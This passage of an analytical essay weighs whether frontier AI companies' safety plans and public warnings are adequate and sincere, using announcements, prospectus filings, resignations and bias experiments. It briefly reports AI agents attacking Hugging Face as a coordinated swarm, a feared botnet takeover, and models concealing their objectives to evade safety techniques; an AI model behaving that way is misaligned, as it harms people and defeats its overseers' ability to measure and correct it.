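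He describes one way this works. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false impression of what recruits value.

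It is hard to know how much of rivals' behaviour Anthropic has caused. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* points out that several companies might adopt similar safety frameworks because they face the same pressure from regulators. Anthropic's influence is clearer in one case. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Sam Altman called this "a great idea" the same day and said OpenAI would do it too, in a post reproduced in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026). Pressure from regulators can't explain such a quick response, and Altman named Amodei's proposal as the reason.

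Mowshowitz later wrote that both companies had given evaluators some access, but not the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, OpenAI made the same promise as Anthropic and, like Anthropic, did not fully keep it. Companies can also copy each other's weaker practices. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first to write a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law. A rival that wanted to do the same could now cite the industry's most safety-minded company.

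### The comparison with the alternative

A careful company might improve its rivals through a race to the top, but this does not explain why it should build dangerous technology at all. Anthropic calls its decision to do so "a calculated bet", in a phrase quoted by Lawfare. It believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. On this view, critics should compare a plan with what would happen without it, not with perfect safety.

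A company's argument for building powerful AI has four premises. Other companies would go on building it if the company stopped. The company is more careful than whoever would take its place. Being at the frontier lets it reduce the danger, through its own models or its influence on others. And its presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel this benefit.

Amodei accepts that there is a tension in the last of these arguments, since "being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose that the risk of catastrophe would be 20% if Anthropic had never existed, and that its good influence alone would lower this to 15%. Suppose also that its presence makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, and that each lost year of preparation adds 3 percentage points. Anthropic then lowers the risk to 18% if those systems arrive one year sooner, but raises it to 21% if they arrive two years sooner. These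 numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but anyone making the argument needs some estimate of the acceleration as well as of the influence.

Comparing Anthropic with its absence also leaves out other options, such as staying close behind the leader. Amodei writes that the race to the top still works from that position to some extent, though less powerfully, which is hard to reconcile with the comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz objects that if even the best company's practices are "woefully inadequate", as he thinks Anthropic's are, then drawing others into a capability race to spread those practices is not worthwhile.

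Another problem for the second premise is that staff at several rival companies each believe theirs is the careful one, and most of them must be wrong. In the comments on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, leogao writes that his colleagues at OpenAI do argue that if they didn't do the work, someone else would. This is a weaker claim than Anthropic's, which is that the replacement would be worse. If a replacement would do exactly the same work, an employee does neither harm nor good by staying.

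There is some evidence that it would be. Even after resigning, Jacob Coxon called Anthropic more responsible than OpenAI. Critics could collect more evidence by asking the staff of each company to rank the others, since someone at OpenAI or Google DeepMind has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

A company can be right that it is careful and still help create the situation it describes. Suppose five companies would all prefer that everyone stop, but each expects the other four to continue whatever it does. All five therefore continue. Each is right about the others, and each gives the others a reason to continue. Stopping alone would achieve little, but an agreement among all five to stop would give them what they want.

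It therefore matters whether Amodei would want everyone to stop if they could. In his November essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That reason would disappear if those states paused too. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would remain. Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, his defence depends on the claim that AI can be built safely as well as on a comparison with less careful rivals, and a critic may fairly ask him to defend that claim.

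Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This fits the comparison, since a careful company has no advantage if nobody can succeed. But if success were merely unlikely, say one chance in ten for Anthropic and one in twenty for its rivals, the comparison would still favour continuing. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would notice if building AI safely were impossible.

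Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and objects to letting the company in the lead decide how fast the race should go. Like von Thun's, his objection is about who should have power.

### From transparency to a slower pace

The companies' case changed during 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) set out to make "a battle plan" against the risks of AI. In it, Amodei warned against "doomerism" and wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. He did not say that Anthropic's own plan was enough to protect the world. He mainly asked governments to require companies to be transparent, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reports he thought was the right place to start. By June, he wanted governments to be able to block a model.

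In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

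Amodei thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them would have taught developers little about alignment. He says current models are a "gold mine" of insight into how training goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slower pace gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities and they used that time to work on alignment.

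Amodei's plan has three steps: each company gives outside evaluators permanent access, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second requires other companies to agree, and a deal between competitors to slow down may also be illegal. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the US government to waive antitrust law to allow such a deal. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and announced that Anthropic had delayed some releases.

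OpenAI had been moving in the same direction. Six days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’* reports that he said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that "broader interventions are required".

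Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his first reply didn't endorse all of Amodei's plan. In a longer explanation a few days later, reported in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*, he said that pacing doesn't mean stopping, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the risks are acceptable, before some training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman thought companies should improve their practices without waiting for legislation, but would need the government's help with international coordination.

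### What this concedes about adequacy

Pachocki comes close to admitting that the present plans will soon be inadequate if development continues at full speed. Amodei is less blunt, but he says that investing in safety is no longer enough unless the pace also slows. Altman concedes that companies designed responsible scaling policies and preparedness frameworks mainly around the release of finished models, and says they now need tools for the development period. A company that followed such a framework perfectly could still have an accident during training.

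None of them concedes that the methods would fail if developers had enough time. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that an extra year or two is nowhere near enough. Amodei is confident that it would make a large difference, but in his essay he asserts this more than he argues for it. Some politicians also thought his plan fell short, without questioning his honesty. Congressman Ted Lieu thanked him for his leadership but said evaluators would have "limited effect" if companies couldn't control their models, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off. Congressman Ro Khanna wanted a ban on self-improving AI.

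If a plan works only when the whole industry slows down, its adequacy depends on whether that happens. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. There has since been some progress. The White House accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators, and the United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither limits how fast anyone may build. In December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

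The companies' new position also changes how much their lobbying matters. When Anthropic's main promise was about its own models, a weak bill was a reason to doubt its sincerity about regulation. Now that Amodei says safety depends on rules for the whole industry, the bills Anthropic drafts are in effect part of its safety plan. A bill that made dangerous models hard to block would make that plan less adequate, whatever Anthropic intended.

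## Evidence on whether the companies believe their plans

A badly drafted bill can weaken a safety plan regardless of anyone's intentions, but anyone deciding whether to rely on a company's promises also needs to know what the company intends. Outsiders can't observe this directly, so they have to infer it from what the company's people say and do. What they say is weak evidence, because a company that fears AI and one that only wants to look responsible will both say that AI is dangerous.

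A company's actions can be better evidence of what it believes than its statements. A costly signal is an action that shows belief or intent because someone without that belief or intent would lose too much by taking it. If an insincere person would take the action just as readily as a sincere one, it isn't evidence of sincerity, however large the sacrifice.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to be pretending as to be sincere, and the company then delays a model. Suppose also that 50 of every 100 sincere companies would delay, and 20 of every 100 pretenders would. Then 50 of the 70 companies that delay are sincere, so the observer should raise her confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to about 71%. If delaying hurt companies so little that 40 of the 100 pretenders did it too, she should raise it only to about 56%.

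The same delay is almost no evidence about whether the company's plan works. A sincere company whose methods will fail is about as likely to delay as one whose methods will succeed, because neither knows whether its methods will work.

A delay is also better evidence that a company fears AI than that it trusts its plan, since someone may fear AI because she thinks the plan is bad. Amodei and Hubinger both fear AI, but Amodei thinks developers who make the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence. Most of the evidence about sincerity concerns whether the companies fear AI rather than whether they trust their plans.

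### What the founders said before they had companies

Scott Alexander's October 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten collects what the companies' leaders said about the danger before they had anything to sell. The clearest case is Amodei, who debated strategy with Yudkowsky and others in a 62-page discussion in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and then agreed to give $10 million to AI safety after a conference in Puerto Rico.

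Shane Legg of Google DeepMind is a similar example. He warned about superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Such early warnings are evidence against the view that these men invented the danger as advertising.

Altman and Musk had more of a stake in AI than Alexander suggests. By May 2015 Altman was proposing an AI laboratory to Musk, so he may already have had one in mind when he wrote his warning in February. Musk had bought shares in DeepMind and another AI start-up, though he said this was to keep an eye on the field. This slightly weakens the evidence about Altman and Musk but does not affect the evidence about Amodei.

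Alexander also points to people who have never had a stake. He cites a survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at AI conferences. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, now both warn the public about AI. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If so many academics with nothing to sell fear AI, an executive's claim to fear it too needs no special explanation. That should raise an observer's initial estimate of how likely an executive is to be sincere, but it can't show that any particular executive is.

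An old statement can't prove what someone believes today either. It is even weaker evidence of belief in a current plan, since none of these plans existed in 2013 or 2015. Amodei's wish for companies to coordinate is a partial exception. In a 2017 podcast interview, while working at OpenAI, he worried about an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped that they could learn to cooperate. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. When Amodei now asks companies to agree on a slower pace, he is asking for something he wanted before Anthropic existed. There is no comparable early record for the RSP or for the idea of using AI to align its successors.

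Altman also said in his 2015 warning that he hoped regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He then founded a company that he presumably counts among the good guys. He seems to have been sincerely afraid, but he already held a belief that would suit the head of an AI company.

### Shares that employees gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024. OpenAI wanted him to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and he refused even though, according to Alexander, this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo said the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the agreements became public, OpenAI announced that it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned, so he lost far less than he had expected. His refusal is still strong evidence of what he believed, because he expected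 the larger loss when he refused.

Alexander estimates that Jacob Coxon, too, probably gave up millions of dollars by resigning from Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested. Someone could fake alarm to become famous or start a new career, but few people would give up that much money for the chance. It is also hard to see these resignations as part of a scheme to raise the companies' valuations, since both men said publicly that their former employers could not be trusted to act responsibly.

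The people who left made the sacrifice, so their departures are mainly evidence of what they believed. The departures support the claim that well-informed insiders think AI could kill everyone. They don't show that the people who stayed think so, because the jobs pay well and a cynic would stay too. Alexander says dozens of others have left to raise the alarm, but the companies have thousands of staff, so these departures can't show what a typical employee thinks.

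People who have left a company can be useful witnesses to what their former colleagues believe. When Coxon said the fears of Anthropic's staff were genuine, he no longer had a job to protect and had just criticized the company in public, so he had little reason to flatter it. His doubts about how seriously OpenAI's staff take the danger are only his impression, but he worked at both companies.

Kokotajlo's resignation, unusually, also concerned a company's plan. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. One of the most expensive signals anyone has sent about a company's plan therefore came from an employee who did not trust the company to carry it out.

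### The announcements of 30 November 2026

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced a delay in training as well as the pause in general releases. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

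Delaying the training of a more powerful model is much closer to what Anthropic's 2023 pledge would have required than holding back a finished one is. The six-week delay may also weaken Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, it is almost half the lead. But the delay doesn't affect any model that Anthropic sells today, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research will continue and make up for part of the lost time.

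Sceptics soon argued that Anthropic gave up little by delaying. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer who uses Anthropic's products objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. He notes that Anthropic had listed on Nasdaq eleven days earlier, that its products had arrived on schedule, and that its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. He also found that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, which said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month".

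The prospectus makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay. The programmer believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The disclosure also undermines his use of the share price. If investors had known about the delay for a month, the rise on 30 November can't show what they thought it would cost. He also concedes that the rise may have had another cause, since index funds had to buy the shares that day.

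His complaint about timing is weaker than it looks. He argues that Anthropic's warnings keep coming close to product launches and fundraising, though he admits he can't prove anyone planned it. Anthropic released major models on 22 September and 9 November, published its prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Of the 70 days from 22 September to 30 November, 59 fall within eleven days of one of those events. An essay published on a random day in that period would therefore have had an 84% chance of coming as close to one of them as Amodei's did.

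The purpose of the delay is a stronger reason for doubt. By the programmer's account, Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was delaying to protect its weights from theft. Weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, so a company that didn't care about catastrophe might also wait until it could guard them. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but any owner of valuable secrets would want to fix those. The work on alignment is harder to explain by commercial self-interest, though better-behaved models are also easier to sell.

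So the delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders fear what they are building, but its likelihood ratio is probably closer to that of the cheap delay in the example than to that of the expensive one. Anthropic's earlier delay of its Mythos-class models was stronger evidence, because it also cost the company revenue from a finished product.

Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The programmer points out that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and that Amodei did not say anyone would check. A company that only pretended to believe its safety plan could also accept a two-week delay, so the rule is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. Amodei called the rule an experiment, and it may be useful as one.

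A few hours later, OpenAI published its own announcement, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. It contains no new delay. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and states that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Nobody can yet build superintelligence, so this promise doesn't require OpenAI to give anything up today. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about a problem that he is unusually well placed to address.

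OpenAI can point to its pause in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". While it lasted, the pause seems to have stopped more of the company's work than Anthropic's postponement of one training run. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny by then. Fortune (2026) reports that it had earlier paused some training in response to the Hugging Face attack. After an embarrassing accident, a company that cares only about its reputation and legal bills will often pause too. If a sincere company would pause 90% of the time and an insincere one 70%, a pause should raise an observer's confidence that the company is sincere only from 50% to about 56%.

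OpenAI also published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although rivals could learn from the figures. The disadvantage to OpenAI was small, but the company accepted it without being forced to by an accident.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company must file an S-1, which includes its prospectus, before it can sell shares to the American public for the first time. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that 93 of its 335 pages list risks to the business, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing. One listed risk is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged this concern exists even "within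 our organization".

Although companies can be sued over what they write in an S-1, the warning is weak evidence of what the company believes, because the law penalizes omitting a risk far more than it penalizes excessive caution. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue if the filing left out an important fact. Specific warnings also help a company defend its optimistic forecasts in court. Suppose Anthropic's lawyers thought there was one chance in a thousand that leaving out a risk would lead to $10 billion in claims. The omission would have an expected cost of $10 million, and a paragraph about the risk costs almost nothing, so they would include it even if nobody at the company was worried about the risk.

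In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, says that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore poor evidence of sincerity. The warning about humanity is slightly better evidence, since it is not standard language. But Anthropic had said similar things in public for years, so leaving it out would have been risky whatever its leaders believed.

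Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that the filing plays down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is much more alarming than saying that AI could pose risks.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible in the document that investors read before buying its shares. This is evidence against the theory that Anthropic exaggerates the danger of AI to raise its valuation. If frightening people made its shares more valuable, the company would have had a strong reason to describe the danger vividly in that document.

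The same finding reflects less well on Anthropic's promises. Mowshowitz thinks the company also played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, it told investors that it would host outside evaluators unilaterally but slow down only along with the rest of the industry, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. In his November essay, Amodei asked for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company can consistently want a law against something it expects to do without one. But a company can be sued for promising investors more than it intends to deliver, so the filing is probably a better guide than the essay to what Anthropic would do without such a law.

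The filing also gives some idea of whether Anthropic could hold back a model. According to Mowshowitz, the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its founders control 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, so outside shareholders can't outvote them if they decide to delay a release.

However, the Wall Street Journal's report on the draft, which Mowshowitz quotes, put Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and the company can't cancel most of it. It could use the computers for other work during a delay, as it is doing now, but a pause of several years would leave it paying for computers it had rented to grow. The contracts suggest that Anthropic isn't planning on a long pause and that starting one would be a very strong signal, though they don't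 show that the founders would refuse to stop.

### What people say in private

Private conversations can help test the two main charges of insincerity. Executives should sound calmer in private than in public if their warnings are hype, and more frightened if their safety plans are a façade. According to Coxon, many executives choose sensible phrases for the press and admit to more fear in private, which goes against the charge of hype. This fits the charge of façade, but it also fits an executive who believes in his plan and doesn't want to start a panic.

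Altman's public statements have changed in a way that fits Coxon's account. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In September 2026, when his own company had far more capable systems, he told Axios (2026) that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that caution was "extremely warranted". He may have become less afraid as he learned more about the technology, and he may also have found that the head of a large company can't speak as freely as a blogger.

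The journalist Jasmine Sun has collected private views more systematically, in off-the-record conversations of about an hour each with researchers at the leading AI companies. She described the results in a June 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. When Sun asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them said that they had no idea, that it was a scary time, and that there might not be many jobs left. They gave various reasons for building AI anyway, including hope for humanity, a belief that nobody can stop the technology, and a wish to secure their own future before it arrives.

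Sun's interviews are good evidence that fear of AI's effects is real and widespread among staff, because researchers have less reason to perform in an anonymous conversation than in a press release. But she chose the interviewees herself, and some were friends. The question about the 17-year-old was also mainly about work, and someone can be certain AI will destroy jobs and still think talk of extinction is silly.

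Sun also met some influential people in the AI world who did not mind whether humans stay in charge. One of them worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, might still be running things after AGI. She doesn't think this view is common inside the companies. But someone who held it and helped write a safety plan would be insincere in an unusual way, because they could believe every technical claim in the plan without wanting it to achieve its goal.

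Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, which claimed that it had betrayed its founding mission as a non-profit, has made public many early messages that were written in private. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk to propose a laboratory. He wrote that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. His private view matched his public one, at least on the danger. The email also shows that the argument about less careful rivals, on which AI companies now rely heavily, was already present when OpenAI was first proposed.

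Brockman's private notes from 2017 are more awkward for OpenAI. He wrote that he did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because that would have been a lie if they turned it into a company three months later. The notes are about OpenAI's legal structure, not its safety plan. They show that a founder privately doubted OpenAI would remain a non-profit, which its supporters were relying on, and understood why saying otherwise would be dishonest. Both sides in a lawsuit choose the records that help them, so a few striking lines may misrepresent what someone usually thought.

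Page Hedley told the New Yorker, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that when he presented his plan for avoiding an arms race, Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the same time, constantly insisted that its work was too dangerous to release. An outsider who asked in 2017 whether OpenAI believed in the danger could have got opposite answers from the two of them. Brockman has since signed the statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. He may well have changed his mind in nine years, but the statement alone isn't enough to show that he has.

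### Fear of AI and trust in the plan

Evidence that anyone trusts the plans is harder to find. Amodei says in general terms that he does, writing in his November essay that "I believe it is possible to build AI safely". Mowshowitz can find no explanation of why Amodei believes this, and adds that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. If so, Amodei would say the same thing whether or not he was convinced, so his statement is weak evidence either way. But the missing explanation doesn't show that he is pretending, since people sincerely believe many things they have never argued for properly.

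Moving staff is better evidence of what a company believes. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that run its models and make them more capable. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. That is only about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but they would be hard to replace. A company that thought alignment research was hopeless would gain little except publicity by assigning its best engineers to it, and it could get much the same publicity by moving less valuable people. The move therefore suggests that Anthropic's leaders expect this work to help and that they thought the previous effort was too small.

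In the prospectus, Anthropic comments more directly on the leading companies' shared plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. Nolan quotes its warning that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". CBS News reports that it also told investors that flaws its models pass on to later ones could be "difficult to detect or remediate". Critics of the plan point to the same weaknesses. But a list of risks doesn't show how likely they are, and a company that was fairly confident in its plan would have had to publish much the same warnings.

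OpenAI's leaders sound less confident than Amodei. MyJoyOnline quotes Jakub Pachocki's concern that "no one is prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine ...". In its November statement, OpenAI writes that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. If so, people could lose control even if OpenAI solved alignment, the main focus of its research plan. A company that was only trying to reassure the public would be unlikely to volunteer this.

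A critic who says that OpenAI's leaders don't fully believe in their own plan may therefore be right. But the leaders say so themselves, so this is not much of an accusation of dishonesty. It would become one if the leaders told customers or lawmakers that the plan was enough.

Staff accounts can't settle whether the companies believe their plans. Resignations and anonymous interviews mostly reveal what researchers fear, while executives decide how long to delay a model. Anthropic's next decision about a delay is due in January 2027. UA.News reports that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by then. An extension would be a stronger sign of belief than the first six weeks, because it would cost more and Anthropic now has public shareholders to answer to. If training starts on time, outsiders won't know whether the company met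 its standard or lowered it, unless the evaluators it has given access are free to tell them.

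## Evidence on how far incentives bend belief

In January, wanting to start training could lead Anthropic's leaders to believe, sincerely but wrongly, that their security is good enough to do so. Asking them wouldn't reveal this bias. Psychologists and economists have measured it in other settings, mostly by assigning people a side at random and paying them for accurate answers. Random assignment prevents people from choosing the side they already agree with, and the payment gives anyone who is only pretending to agree with their assigned side a reason to stop.

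This method works even when nobody knows the right answer. If a coin flip decides who argues for the plaintiff and who for the defendant, the two groups should make the same predictions on average. Spamann (2019) points out in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that if the averages differ, at least one group must be wrong.

### Lawsuits with randomly assigned sides

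The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995). Ninety-four people, working in pairs, read about an injured motorcyclist who was suing a car driver for $100,000. One member of each pair represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each said what settlement would be fair and predicted what a judge would award, and was paid if the prediction was accurate. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the case, and others afterwards.

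Everyone had the same interest in the outcome by the time they made their predictions, but the two sides disagreed much more if they had known their roles while reading. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, calculate that knowing early widened the gap by 0.93 standard deviations for the judge's award and 1.09 for the fair settlement (a standard deviation measures how widely answers normally vary). So having a stake while reading the evidence mattered more than having one when making the prediction. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed this and related experiments and concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

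Timing may matter at AI companies too. If the experiment's findings apply there, Amodei's early view that AI is dangerous is more trustworthy than his view of Anthropic's safety policy, which he formed while running the company.

The original figures were probably too high. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and found an effect about half as large on average, at 0.65 standard deviations for the fair settlement and 0.39 for the judge's award. The bias shrank more for the judge's award, which was the question with a right answer.

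Spamann found that being assigned a side to argue can bias people's predictions very quickly. Over six semesters, 391 students at two leading American law schools took part in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant and one played a justice. Most had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. Over half of those who had argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. The justices fell in between. Students who had received their roles five days earlier were about as biased as those who got them in class.

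In two of the semesters, Spamann also reminded a random half of the students that they had been advocates and that he now wanted the opinion of a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the 26-point gap had a margin of error of 26 points, so the reminder may have helped more than the experiment could detect. A different remedy has better support. In a 1997 experiment that Spamann cites, Babcock and colleagues eliminated the bias by asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case before they negotiated. Telling an AI company's staff to be objective about a model may therefore achieve less than making them list the ways their safety case could be wrong.

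In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American attorneys to predict the results of their own cases, and these predictions also favoured the side each attorney represented. However, lawyers have some choice about whom they work for, so selection could explain part of this.

### Debaters who had to argue either side

Classroom exercises and one-hour experiments don't show whether skilled people with something at stake would be as biased. Schwardmann and colleagues tested this at four international debating competitions, with 473 debaters from 58 countries. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and then answered a survey just before the debate.

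The survey asked debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For the motion on free movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters on the proposition side rated statements that helped their side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than debaters on the other side did. Debaters also predicted whether the proposition would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, and the gap between the two sides was about 6 points. This question excluded their own debate, so confidence in their own skill can't explain the gap.

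An hour of hearing the other side's arguments did little to bring the debaters' beliefs closer together. Afterwards, the two sides still differed by about 5 points on the facts and 8 on who would win, although debaters could now list more arguments for the opposing side. On the second day of the online competitions, the gap on the facts was still about 80% as large as just after the debates.

Debaters had a financial reason to answer honestly, because more accurate answers gave them a better chance of a prize. At the two online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize from 5 to 50 euros for some questions, and this did not clearly reduce the bias. That fits honest belief better than pretence, but the test is weaker than the tenfold increase suggests. Debaters were only about four percentage points less likely to win the prize than the adjudicators, who had no side, so even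 with 50 euros on offer, their bias lost them about 2 euros on average, an amount a loyal debater might not care about.

Debaters with more than the median number of years of practice showed about half as much bias on the facts as the others, but just as much in predicting who would win. The adjudicators, who are experienced debaters themselves, predicted the bias fairly well, so people in the debating world know about it and still have it. Part of the cause seems to be that debaters think of more arguments for their own side and don't correct for having searched harder for them.

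The effect was only about 21% of the average in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that researchers may choose unusually divisive topics for the laboratory, and that journals may prefer to publish large effects. The bias also varied widely between motions. Both findings are reasons not to assume that AI company staff are as biased as participants in laboratory studies with dramatic results.

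### What advisers believe in private

People who argue for a side in public might still hold a neutral view in private. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They divided 112 participants into groups of four: the buyer of a company, the seller, and an adviser to each. All four read the same information. The advisers wrote reports for their clients, then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. Advisers earned an extra $3 if this private valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the value given by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

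The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. If they had only been pretending, these private figures should have been about the same. The advisers knew that their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought that their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but they were $4.2 million below the experts. In a second experiment with the same company, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were.

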